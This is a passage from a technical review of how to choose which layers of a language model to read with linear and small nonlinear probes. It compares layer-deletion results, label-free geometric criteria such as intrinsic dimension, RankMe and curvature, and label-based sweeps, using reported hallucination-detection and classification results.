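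The effect of deleting a layer also varied by task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on one mathematics dataset but only about 1% on a coding dataset. Deleting layer 23 from Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on mathematics and lowered it by about 6% on coding. Yet the cosine scores looked much the same on every dataset. Choosing probe layers without labels may miss such differences too, since the best probe layer also depends on the task. But the scores were raw, uncentred cosines averaged over all tokens, and dominant dimensions can badly distort such cosines. The experiments don't show how well debiased CKA on standardised activations would have done.

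Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers, using each task's training data to choose which ones. The full model averaged 70.0% accuracy on eight tests. The average fell to 59.5% when they chose layers by cosine similarity, and to 67.5% when they repeatedly deleted the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least. The second method took 4.6 hours on average, compared with nine minutes for cosine similarity.

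Fine-tuning the models after cutting removed most of this difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score, models with a quarter of their layers deleted scored 60.5 when the layers were chosen by accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by cosine similarity, and random deletion was competitive with both. With half the layers deleted, the scores were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random deletion. Cosine similarity is therefore useful for choosing which layers to delete, but its advantage over random deletion appears only when the cut is severe.

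### Why deletion can't tell us what a probe will lose

Let $h^{(m)}$ be the usual vector at layer $m$, and let $\tilde h^{(m)}$ be the vector there after we delete the update $f_k$ of an earlier layer. From the formula for the residual stream,

$$\tilde h^{(m)} = h^{(m)} - f_k(h^{(k)}) + \sum_{l=k+1}^{m-1}\Big[f_l(\tilde h^{(l)}) - f_l(h^{(l)})\Big].$$

The middle term is the missing update. The sum is the response of all the layers in between to their changed inputs. These layers may amplify the damage, as in the theorem, or compensate for it. A deletion test measures the combined effect on the model's output.

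When we leave a layer off the short list of layers to probe, both of these terms are zero, because the model runs as usual and every later vector still includes what the omitted layer wrote. The effects of deleting layers also accumulate. If each deletion changed 5% of a model's predictions, independently of the others, ten deletions would leave $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of them unchanged. Ignoring ten layers when we train a probe changes none of the model's predictions.

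A layer can therefore be essential to the model but redundant for probing. OLMo probably can't work without layer 16 because later layers depend on what it writes to the residual stream. If that information stays there and is easy to read, a probe at layer 18 or 20 may do as well as one at layer 16. The same is true in the theorem's construction, where the next layer amplifies the answer and makes it easier to read.

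The opposite case is more dangerous for someone drawing up a short list. Suppose layer 20 computes whether an earlier statement was false, the model never uses this to predict the next token, and layer 24 erases it. Deleting layer 20 wouldn't change the output, but a short list without layers 20 to 23 would miss the best probe. Lad and colleagues found that the last few layers of their models have the highest density of "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens and may also erase features that earlier layers built. This could be one reason probe accuracy on some tasks falls in the later layers.

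Lad and colleagues also describe a stage in the early to middle layers that makes little progress towards the next-token prediction. They cite work in which probe accuracy for places and dates rose steeply over these layers. Deleting a single layer also harms a model least in the middle of the stack. So the layers that look safest to delete may overlap with those where the choice of layer matters most to a probe.

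A linear probe may still need layers that a small nonlinear network can be trained to replace. When Dorszewski and colleagues replaced the entire transformer stack of their speech models with one or two small trained layers, most models kept more than 95% of their accuracy. A linear classifier with no stack below it reached only 79%, compared with at least 97% for the full models. The features entering the stack evidently contained nearly everything needed to recognise the words, but a linear probe couldn't extract all of it.

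### Probes that read fewer layers

Lad and colleagues cite *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) as suggesting that 85% of the neurons are redundant in BERT-type models, which are older and smaller than most current language models. The redundant neurons may be spread over every layer, though, so we can't infer from this figure how many layers a probe can do without.

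In a more recent test, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would need a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to answer a question. They labelled each question by making the model answer without tools and checking whether it failed. The probe was a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, with 900 training questions and 2,250 test questions. Its input was either all layers joined into one vector, the middle layer alone or the last layer alone. The table gives the AUROC for each input.

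| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

Keeping only the middle layer reduced performance by between 0.024 and 0.059. The loss is small given that this discards up to 80 of 81 vectors, counting the embedding, but it occurred in all six models. Sun and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the network.

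Regularisation could explain part of the loss. Suppose that all $k$ layers held exactly the same vector. A probe on one layer, with weights $w$, would have a penalty proportional to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. A probe on all $k$ copies could give each copy the weights $w/k$ and produce identical scores, with a penalty proportional to

$$k\left\lVert \frac{w}{k}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{k}.$$

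Joining similar layers therefore weakens the penalty even when the extra layers add no information. Sun and colleagues used $\lambda = 10{,}000$ throughout, which was close to the best value for the all-layer probes. If the single-layer probes also used this value, their penalty was in effect up to 81 times as strong as that of the all-layer probes. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold for the all-layer probes lowered their AUROC by 0.002 to 0.022, so tuning $\lambda$ separately for single layers might recover some of the difference.

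Sun and colleagues fixed the middle and last positions in advance, so they didn't use similarity in this experiment. They also didn't try the best single layer or a few evenly spaced ones. We can't tell whether the remaining loss comes from reading too few layers or from reading the wrong one. A handful of layers might have matched the full set, however we chose them.

### Four layers out of 36

In *BLADE*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing a handful of layers to probe. Their probe monitors a model as it reasons through a mathematics problem and stops the reasoning once the model can answer correctly. To label a stopping point, they had the model answer from that point 16 times, and they kept the point only if all 16 answers were right or all 16 were wrong.

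They chose the probe's layers with these labels:

1. Train a probe on all layers and freeze it.
2. Give each layer an adjustable weight and let only the four layers with the highest weights through. Train the weights so that a new classifier predicts the labels and also matches the frozen probe.
3. Repeat the search ten times and keep the four layers chosen most often.
4. Train a new probe on those four layers.

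The ten searches mostly chose different layers. Fu and colleagues compared each pair of chosen sets by dividing the number of layers they shared by the number of distinct layers in the two sets combined. The average was 0.119 for Qwen3-8B and 0.133 for Qwen3-4B. Two sets of four that share a single layer score $1/7$, or 0.143, so a typical pair shared at most one layer. Random sets of four from 36 layers would average about 0.07. Yet very different sets of layers can evidently be almost equally good, since the AUROC hardly varied between searches. It averaged 0.871 for Qwen3-8B and 0.866 for Qwen3-4B, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.003.

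These sets all came from searches for layers that worked well, so this doesn't mean that every set is equally good. Fu and colleagues therefore also tried simpler choices, scoring each by the share of tokens it saved, with a bonus for any gain in accuracy and a larger deduction for any loss. The table gives the average score over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Layers the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
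|---|---|---|
| Four, chosen with labels | 0.213 | 0.175 |
| Four, fixed set from an earlier method | 0.199 | 0.169 |
| Four at random, average of ten sets | 0.166 | 0.151 |
| Four adjacent middle layers | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Four evenly spaced | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| All layers | 0.103 | 0.147 |
| Best single layer on validation data | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Last layer | −0.006 | 0.054 |
| Worst single layer | −0.162 | 0.024 |

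Evenly spaced layers did as well as layers chosen with labels on Qwen3-4B, but worse on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, the evenly spaced probe stopped the model slightly earlier, after 5,755 tokens on average instead of 5,896, but accuracy was 73.7% instead of 75.2%. The evenly spaced set also scored a little below the average random set on that model, which suggests some of these differences are noise. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each but count as much as the others.

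Four adjacent layers in the middle of the stack did at least as well as four evenly spaced layers on both models, and clearly better than the best single layer, although a similarity rule would normally keep only one layer from such a group. Adjacent layers may contain different information about whether the model can already answer. They may also contain the same information with different noise, so that combining them gives a more reliable reading, as averaging neighbouring layers does in some hallucination detectors. A larger input also gives the probe more weights to train, which could explain some of the gain. High similarity is therefore a weak reason to keep only one layer of a group in a monitor that combines layers.

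In these experiments, reading all layers was worse than reading four, whereas in Sun and colleagues' experiments it was better than reading one. These results are compatible because the best number of layers depends on the probe as well as on where the information is. A heavily regularised linear probe can give most of its inputs little or no weight, but a larger network with 36 layers of input can more easily fit noise.

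### A monitor that reads one layer

If one layer gives a strong detector, probing more layers adds less. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful prompts for diffusion language models from the activations of a single layer. These models work in several passes, and the layer produces a new vector on each pass, which a linear probe scores. If too many scores fall near the cut-off between safe and unsafe, a more complex probe classifies the prompt.

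With LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the version whose second probe is a small MLP reached an F1 of 89.5 on one set of prompts. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. Here it is averaged over the safe and unsafe classes and runs from 0 to 100.) A separate language model, fine-tuned as a safety filter on the same data, reached 89.9. A linear probe on the last pass alone got 86.6, and one on the average of all passes got 87.6. The advantage over the linear probes came from a better readout and a better classifier, with no additional layers.

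These comparisons vary the probe and the passes it reads, so they can't show how much a second layer would have added or whether a similarity rule would have picked a better layer. The result was also weaker on unfamiliar prompts. Without retraining, the same detector had an F1 of 73.2 on a dataset of real conversations, compared with 80.4 for the safety filter. Other layers might transfer better, but testing only on familiar prompts wouldn't reveal that.

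### When many sets of layers work

None of these probe experiments chose layers by similarity, but they show that a probe can often read a small part of the stack with little loss in performance, so it is reasonable to probe a short list of layers. If many lists work, though, a good result for layers chosen at transitions would be weak evidence that transitions are a good way to find useful layers.

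Suppose a model has 36 layers, 12 consecutive layers are good enough for the probe, and a list works if it contains at least one of them. A random list of four works with probability

$$1-\binom{24}{4}\Big/\binom{36}{4} = 0.82.$$

Taking every ninth layer, starting at layer 5, always works. So a similarity rule that used no information about the task could succeed on four models out of five and still not beat even spacing.

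If only three consecutive layers are good enough, the random list includes at least one of them 31% of the time. The evenly spaced list includes one for 12 of the 34 possible positions, or 35%. A rule that could reliably locate those three layers would be valuable, so the most useful tests are tasks with a narrow peak, such as Coinflip in Gemma-7B. If a rule repeatedly beat evenly spaced lists of the same length on such tasks, that would be evidence that transitions help. We would learn almost nothing about a rule from its success on Cities, because probes can read that task at most depths.

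## Other ways to choose a layer without labels

Adjacent-layer similarity measures how much a layer changes the representation. Other label-free criteria score each layer by the geometry of its own activations and choose the layer with the best score. Two papers from 2026 test such criteria by probing frozen models, so they are more relevant here than results from pruning or fine-tuning. Neither includes adjacent-layer similarity in its main tables.

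### Effective rank and prompt entropy

Effective rank estimates how many directions a layer's activations use. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the singular values of the matrix $Z$ that holds one vector per text. The score, also known as RankMe, is

$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

*RankMe* (2022) introduced a score for how many directions a model's activations spread over, and used it to compare self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data. Activations that spread equally over 50 directions and no others score 50. To choose among the layers of one model, Wang and colleagues take the layer with the highest score. They justify this with Cover's theorem, which implies that a random labelling of points is more likely to be linearly separable when the points occupy more dimensions. But a probe's labels aren't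 random, and a layer's activations can spread over hundreds of directions without any of them separating true statements from false ones.

RankMe is much less sensitive to a dominant dimension than CKA is. In the earlier example with one dimension of variance 1,000 and 500 of variance 1, the participation ratio is 2.2 but RankMe is 433, because RankMe uses singular values, which grow with the square root of the variance. However, hundreds of small dimensions containing only noise also raise the score.

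Prompt entropy is the matrix entropy that Goel and colleagues used, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is each squared singular value's share of the total, but computed over the tokens of a single text. A low value means that the layer has compressed the tokens into a few directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, argue that high entropy preserves useful distinctions, but they also found that entropy in the decoder-only Pythia models dips in the middle of the stack, where layers often do best on downstream tasks. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, entropy stays high throughout. So it isn't obvious whether to probe the layer with the highest or the lowest entropy, and the answer may depend on the model.

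### Curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the representation turns from one token to the next. With $z_t$ for the vector at token $t$ and $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ for the step to the next token, the curvature of a text with $T$ tokens is the average angle between successive steps:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

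A straight path has a curvature of 0. If the token vectors were unrelated and equally long, the curvature would be about 120 degrees, because each vector ends one step and starts the next. Wang and colleagues choose the layer with the lowest curvature. They hypothesize that a straighter path means the layer has compressed redundant detail and kept the structure a task needs.

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that curvature in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL is lowest around layer 23, and that it correlates most closely with the model's uncertainty about the next token near that layer. This suggests that information about next-token prediction can be found there, but a probe for something else may need another layer. Curvature also describes the whole path of tokens, so it selects the same layer whether the probe reads the last token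 or the end of the question.

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the term differently, for the angle between successive layer updates as one word passes through the model. This measure is closer to adjacent-layer similarity because it depends on what each layer adds.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a higher effective rank, because the coil extends in three directions.

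The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances from each text's vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$. If the points are spread evenly over that small neighbourhood, the number within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, and the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ satisfies

$$P(\mu_i > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln\mu_i}$$

is a simple estimate of $d$. (Wang and colleagues fit $d$ to the same distribution by linear regression.) The median ratio is 1.072 for $d=10$ and 1.035 for $d=20$, so small errors in the distances matter, and near-duplicate texts can distort the result.

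The case for choosing a layer with high intrinsic dimension comes from Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors from 20-token passages in five models with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They used more distant neighbours than TwoNN does, to reduce the effect of noise at short distances. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens, but it peaked clearly in every model. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. On shuffled text, intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer, which suggests that the peak reflects language processing.

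Linear probes for sentiment and toxicity reached their best accuracy within the peak and stayed close to that accuracy in later layers. The peak therefore marks the depth at which these probes begin to work well. It would be less useful for tasks where accuracy falls in later layers, unless the fall begins well after the peak.

Cheng and colleagues also measured similarity between layers. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up that neighbour's rank at a later layer. The average rank, multiplied by $2/n$, is near 0 when the earlier layer predicts the later layer's neighbours and near 1 when it doesn't. For each layer, they then counted how many consecutive later layers had a score of at most 0.1. This count dipped at the peak in intrinsic dimension, so the peak may lie near a change that a similarity rule would also detect, but they didn't test whether the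 two criteria choose the same layer. CKA gave broadly similar results, but they couldn't interpret the results from neighbour overlap, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

A peak in intrinsic dimension and a valley in prompt entropy can occur at the same depth because intrinsic dimension measures how last-token vectors vary across texts, while prompt entropy measures how token vectors vary within one text. A layer could make the tokens of each text more alike while making different texts more distinct.

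| Score | What it compares | Layer usually chosen | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Different texts | Highest score | More directions make labels easier to separate |
| Prompt entropy | Tokens in one text | Disputed | Spread, or else compression, helps the probe |
| Curvature | Successive tokens | Lowest score | A straighter path keeps useful structure |
| Intrinsic dimension | Nearby texts | Highest score or first main peak | More local coordinates mean richer features |

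### Correlation with performance

Skean and colleagues tested layers on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2–16%. They then compared measures of the geometry of Pythia-410M's layers with task performance. All the measures were strongly related to performance, and the strongest included curvature and two measures of how little a layer's output changes when a few characters of the text are corrupted.

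This doesn't show that any of these measures can choose a layer. Skean and colleagues used distance correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1. It doesn't give the direction of a relationship, so it can be high whether the best layers have high or low curvature. It also detects nonlinear relationships. If performance rises smoothly to the middle of the stack and then falls, layer number will have a high distance correlation with performance. Many geometric measures change smoothly with depth and could score well for the same reason.

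### The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension

Wang and colleagues tested the criteria as selection rules for detecting hallucinations. They noticed that intrinsic dimension often has two peaks, one in the intermediate layers and a higher one near the output. They suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one reflects wording, which the model needs for its next token. Their own rule, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), tries to find the earlier peak:

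1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of every layer with TwoNN, using the vectors the probe will read.
2. List every layer whose value is a local maximum, from the bottom of the model to the top.
3. For each of these peaks, look at the next $w$ layers. Discard the peak if the values rise at every step through that window and end above the peak.
4. Choose the earliest peak that remains. If none remains, choose the earliest peak of all.

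Suppose 12 layers have intrinsic dimensions of 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 14, 12, 11, 10, 12, 15 and 13. The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With $w=3$, the rule discards layer 2 because the next three values rise from 9 to 13. It keeps layer 6 because the next three values fall from 12 to 10. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension would give layer 11 instead.

A wider window makes the rule discard fewer peaks, because the values have to rise for longer without a break. With $w=7$, the rule selects layer 2 in the same example, since the seven values after it rise and then fall. Wang and colleagues used $w=7$ for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and $w=3$ for one with 1 billion. They report that detection performance changed little over a wide range of $w$, so their curves may have few such small early peaks. Plotting the curve before trusting the rule would still be wise.

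### How the criteria did at detecting hallucinations

The question-answering test used five datasets. The model received a passage containing the answer for three of them and only the question for the other two. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly or a language model judged it correct. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained a small MLP probe on the last generated token of 9,000 answers, kept 1,000 answers for validation, and tested on between 7,405 and 10,000. They also tested the probes on two summarisation datasets, where the task is to detect summaries that misstate the source.

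Three of the criteria need labels. The validation loss criterion requires training a probe at every layer and keeping the layer with the lowest loss, so it is a kind of layer sweep. The other two use gradients of the validation loss. One measures their size relative to the probe's weights, and the other measures how consistent they are. The table gives the average AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

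| Rule | Labels | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | No | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |
| Validation loss | Yes | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
| Curvature | No | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
| RankMe | No | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | No | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
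| Gradient size | Yes | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Gradient consistency | Yes | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |

FEPoID has the best average in every column, but its lead over validation loss on Llama's answers is only 0.0003. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 on 10,000 balanced test answers is about 0.005, so this is a tie. The results also vary by dataset, with FEPoID ahead by 0.021 on SQuAD and behind by 0.035 on TriviaQA. On Llama-3.2-1B, validation loss had the better average, 0.7105 against 0.7061.

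FEPoID's lead over validation loss is larger on summaries, at 0.017 for Llama and 0.060 for Mistral. It is surprising that a rule that uses no labels beats one that tries the actual probe at every layer. This is possibly because the layer with the lowest validation loss needn't have the highest AUROC. A probe can rank the summaries well but be overconfident, which raises its loss. Choosing the layer by validation AUROC would make the comparison fairer, and is what someone who cares about AUROC would normally do.

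The result for FEPoID also doesn't show how much the intrinsic dimension contributed. Choosing the layer where it was highest worked much worse, so restricting the choice to an early peak matters. But the main tables don't include a probe at a fixed middle layer, which might have done nearly as well because intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle of these models.

Changing the readout made a much larger difference than choosing between rules with such similar scores. Llama often kept generating text after it had answered, sometimes contradicting or repeating itself. When Wang and colleagues read the last token of the first sentence instead, FEPoID's average on Llama rose from 0.7253 to 0.8752. Validation loss scored 0.8748, so the two rules were still nearly equal. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, and its average rose only from 0.8531 to 0.8687.

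### The layers next to the chosen one

Wang and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes on the three layers either side of FEPoID's choice in Llama-3.1-8B to support that choice. The results are also relevant to whether neighbouring layers are interchangeable.

| Layer relative to FEPoID's choice | TriviaQA | SQuAD | PsiloQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| −2 | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.816 |
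| −1 | 0.854 | 0.831 | 0.869 |
| 0 | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| +1 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| +2 | 0.853 | 0.842 | 0.856 |
| +3 | 0.847 | 0.857 | 0.873 |

On TriviaQA, all seven layers score within 0.01 of each other, as we would expect if they were interchangeable. On PsiloQA, the score drops by 0.093 from one layer to the next, then rises by 0.064 at the layer after that. If the drop is real, keeping one layer from a run of similar ones could mean keeping one that scores much worse than its neighbors.

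The drop could also come from the way the probes were trained. The residual stream makes it unlikely that one layer would hide so much information and the next restore most of it. A logistic regression that stopped before converging, or that used a penalty poorly suited to that layer's scale, could produce the same pattern. Retraining the probes with several random splits and penalties would help settle this. Until then, the chosen layer's lead over its neighbours on SQuAD and PsiloQA is weak evidence that FEPoID can pick out a single best layer.

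### The Stable Geometry Index

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) combine several geometric measures into one score, the Stable Geometry Index. For each layer, they compute the effective rank $e$, the TwoNN intrinsic dimension $\delta$, and the condition number $\kappa$, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. They also fit a straight line to the log singular values against their log ranks, and let $x$ be the share of variance the line explains. A high $x$ means the singular values closely follow a power law.

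A hat marks a quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the model's layers, after a logarithm in the case of $e$ and $\delta$. The score is the sum of four parts:

| Part | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | $(1-\hat{x})^2$ | Singular values that depart from a power law |
| Capacity | $\hat{e}(1+\hat{e})$ | Many directions in use |
| Stability | $(1-\hat{\kappa})+(1-\hat{\kappa}_{\text{rank}})+\hat{\delta}$ | No nearly empty directions, high intrinsic dimension |
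| Depth | $d^4(1-d)$, rescaled | A position near 80% of the way up |

Here $\kappa_{\text{rank}}$ is the layer's rank by condition number, and $d$ is its relative depth. The rule chooses the layer with the highest total, or the deepest one if there is a tie. The score has no fitted weights, but its parts can contribute different maximums of about 1, 2, 3 and 1 respectively. The paper is inconsistent about the residual part. The formula gives a higher score for a poor fit to a power law, while an appendix says the score is higher when the error is low. Anyone who implements the score should check the published code.

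The main test has 383 groups, each a combination of encoder, dataset, readout, probe type and data split. An encoder is a model, such as BERT, that processes the whole text at once. The table gives each rule's average gain over the last layer, in percentage points of the task's metric, and how often the rule chose one of the three best layers.

| Rule | Gain over last layer | Chose a top-three layer |
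|---|---|---|
| Oracle layer | 3.00 | 1.000 |
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 0.517 |
| RankMe | 0.45 | 0.428 |
| Last layer | 0.00 | 0.389 |
| Entropy | −0.29 | 0.397 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 0.347 |

The index recovers 40% of the oracle layer's gain, and the 95% confidence interval for its own gain is 0.85 to 1.54 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 383 groups come from only 12 models and eight datasets, and a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations count as separate groups. Batra and colleagues also compared versions of the formula on these groups. For example, replacing the capacity part with plain $\hat{e}$ lowered the gain to 0.96 points, and removing the depth part lowered it to 0.73. If they used such comparisons to choose the formula, the reported gain is somewhat too high, and only tests on new models and datasets can show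 by how much.

On decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots, the index gained only 0.11 points over the last layer, while the oracle layer gained 1.60. But the four decoders had at most about 500 million parameters, and Batra and colleagues tested them only on multiple-choice questions, where the index gained just 0.06 points across all model families. We can't tell whether the weak result comes from the models or the task. In a separate test on the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the index gained 0.89, based on only six results. Where peak layers fall also varies with the model family, as a later section discusses.

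### Cutting off the layers above

In 84 of the 383 groups, the layer selected with the index was in the bottom fifth of the encoder. Probes on these layers scored an average of 2.30 points higher than probes on the last layer. Batra and colleagues conclude that in such cases one could remove the upper 80% of the layers without lowering the probe's score, and running the encoder would take about a fifth of the compute.

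Removing a model's top layers is safer than deleting one from the middle, because the remaining layers produce exactly the same activations as before. If a probe at layer 2 of a 12-layer encoder works well, the ten layers above it can be removed. But an average gain doesn't guarantee a gain in every group, so the shortened encoder still needs a test on labelled examples. Removing layers also saves less memory than computation, because the token embeddings remain. They hold roughly 24 million of BERT-base's 110 million or so parameters, so a two-layer version has a sixth of the layers but is still about a third of the original size.

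The saving applies only when the encoder is run solely to supply features to the probe. There is no saving when the probe monitors a chatbot, because the chatbot runs all its layers anyway.

### Selecting several layers with labels

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) introduces Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), which uses labels to choose several layers that complement each other. LOES first picks the layer from which a ridge regression best predicts the labels, after an adjustment that favours layers with evenly spread variance. It then subtracts from each remaining layer whatever the selected layers can linearly predict, and picks the next layer mainly by how well the remainder predicts the part of the labels still unexplained. It repeats these steps until it has three or four layers.

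The method also penalises a candidate layer $X$ for resembling a selected layer $Y$. The penalty is closely related to linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{Red}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}},$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the participation ratios. Two identical layers with $D=50$ therefore score only 0.14, so the penalty is weak for layers that use many directions. In such cases the subtraction step probably does most of the work of avoiding near-copies.

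On seven text-classification datasets, four layers chosen by LOES gave an average accuracy of 64.9% with the 22-layer encoder ModernBERT. Four layers chosen by intrinsic dimension gave 61.2%, four by entropy 61.1% and four by curvature 55.7%. On the two datasets where the paper also reports a random choice, four random layers beat all three label-free criteria:

| Four layers chosen by | Scenario classification | MTOP topic classification |
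|---|---|---|
| LOES | 78.5% | 94.5% |
| Random choice | 77.5% | 93.9% |
| Entropy | 74.6% | 91.9% |
| Intrinsic dimension | 73.7% | 90.4% |
| Curvature | 61.4% | 76.7% |

The random results are noisy. Three random layers scored only 66.8% on scenario classification, far less than four did. Still, the comparison suggests a weakness in using these scores to choose several layers. A geometric score usually changes slowly with depth, so its four best layers may all be neighbours that hold much the same information. Random layers are usually further apart. Layer similarity could help here even if transitions are uninformative, because it can be used to avoid choosing layers that are nearly the same.

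### The comparison that is missing

Wang and colleagues' setup would need only a few additions to test adjacent-layer similarity. The first step is to train the same probe at every layer of several decoder-only models, with several random seeds. Every selection rule can then be compared on the same results, without further training. The tasks should include some with a narrow peak in probe performance, such as Coinflip.

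A similarity rule could choose the layer just before the sharpest transition, the layer just after it, or the layer most similar to the rest of the largest block. Each version should exclude the first and last layers and use debiased CKA at the probe's readout. These rules could be compared with FEPoID, RankMe, curvature, the Stable Geometry Index and a fixed middle layer by measuring how far the probe's AUROC at each chosen layer falls below its AUROC at the oracle layer.

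The natural baseline for a shortlist of four layers chosen by similarity is four evenly spaced layers, with validation AUROC used to pick the final layer from each list. Another rule worth testing divides the stack into blocks by similarity and takes the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension from each block.

A similarity rule might do well only because transitions tend to occur at useful depths. To check this, we can shift each model's similarity curve by a random number of layers, wrapping around at the ends, and apply the rule again. If the rule does no better on the real curves than on the shifted ones, the exact positions of the transitions don't help. We can also compare the rule with always choosing a fixed middle layer, because a rule that tends to pick middle layers could do better on the real curves for that reason alone.

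The test would need more than a few datasets. Across the five question-answering datasets on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference between FEPoID and validation loss had a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the difference between a similarity rule and the alternative varied as much, it would take about 16 independent combinations of model and dataset to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.005, just low enough to detect an average advantage of 0.01. Results from the same model aren't fully independent, so the test would probably need more than 16.

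## Choosing with labels and testing the short list

Anyone who trains a probe has labels and can also use them to choose the layer, usually with a layer sweep. A label-free rule is useful only when the sweep takes too much compute or is unreliable, and testing the rule's short list still requires labels.

### What a label-free rule saves

Wang and colleagues timed their criteria on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average over five question-answering datasets.

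| Criterion | Labels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, including FEPoID | No | 10.1 |
| RankMe | No | 27.3 |
| Validation loss (a layer sweep) | Yes | 29.6 |
| Curvature | No | 45.2 |
| Gradient consistency | Yes | 57.9 |
| Gradient size | Yes | 58.2 |

Intrinsic dimension is the fastest, but the sweep takes only about 20 seconds longer, and curvature is slower than the sweep. With a hundred tasks on one model, choosing by intrinsic dimension would save about half an hour in total. All the criteria need activations from every layer, so none of them reduces the language model's computation.

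A short list saves more time when each probe is slow to train. If one probe takes an hour, a full sweep of 32 layers takes 32 hours and a short list of four layers takes four.

Scarce labels also make it hard to compare layers. Suppose we have 200 labelled examples, half of them positive, and set aside 40 for validation. An AUROC of about 0.85 then has a standard error of 0.06, which hides most differences between layers. Five-fold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the data in turn for validation, scores all 200 examples and reduces the error to about 0.03. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise than these errors suggest, because we test every layer on the same examples. But with so little data, a fixed middle layer or a label-free rule may do as well as a sweep.

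A label-free rule is probably most useful when activations have to be stored before labels exist. A company might log activations from live conversations now and learn only months later which conversations were part of an attack. It can save every layer for a pilot sample of texts, use those to draw up a short list, and save only four layers from then on. If it already has labels for the pilot sample, it can choose the four with a sweep instead. A label-free rule is also useful when one store of activations has to serve many tasks, some still unknown, or when a monitor has to copy activations off the GPU at every token.

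### What a fixed layer costs

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measured how much a probe's performance drops when its layer is fixed in advance. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples that pair factual answers with hallucinated ones. The models processed these answers but did not generate them. The probe was a strongly regularized logistic regression on the last token's activations. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

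| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
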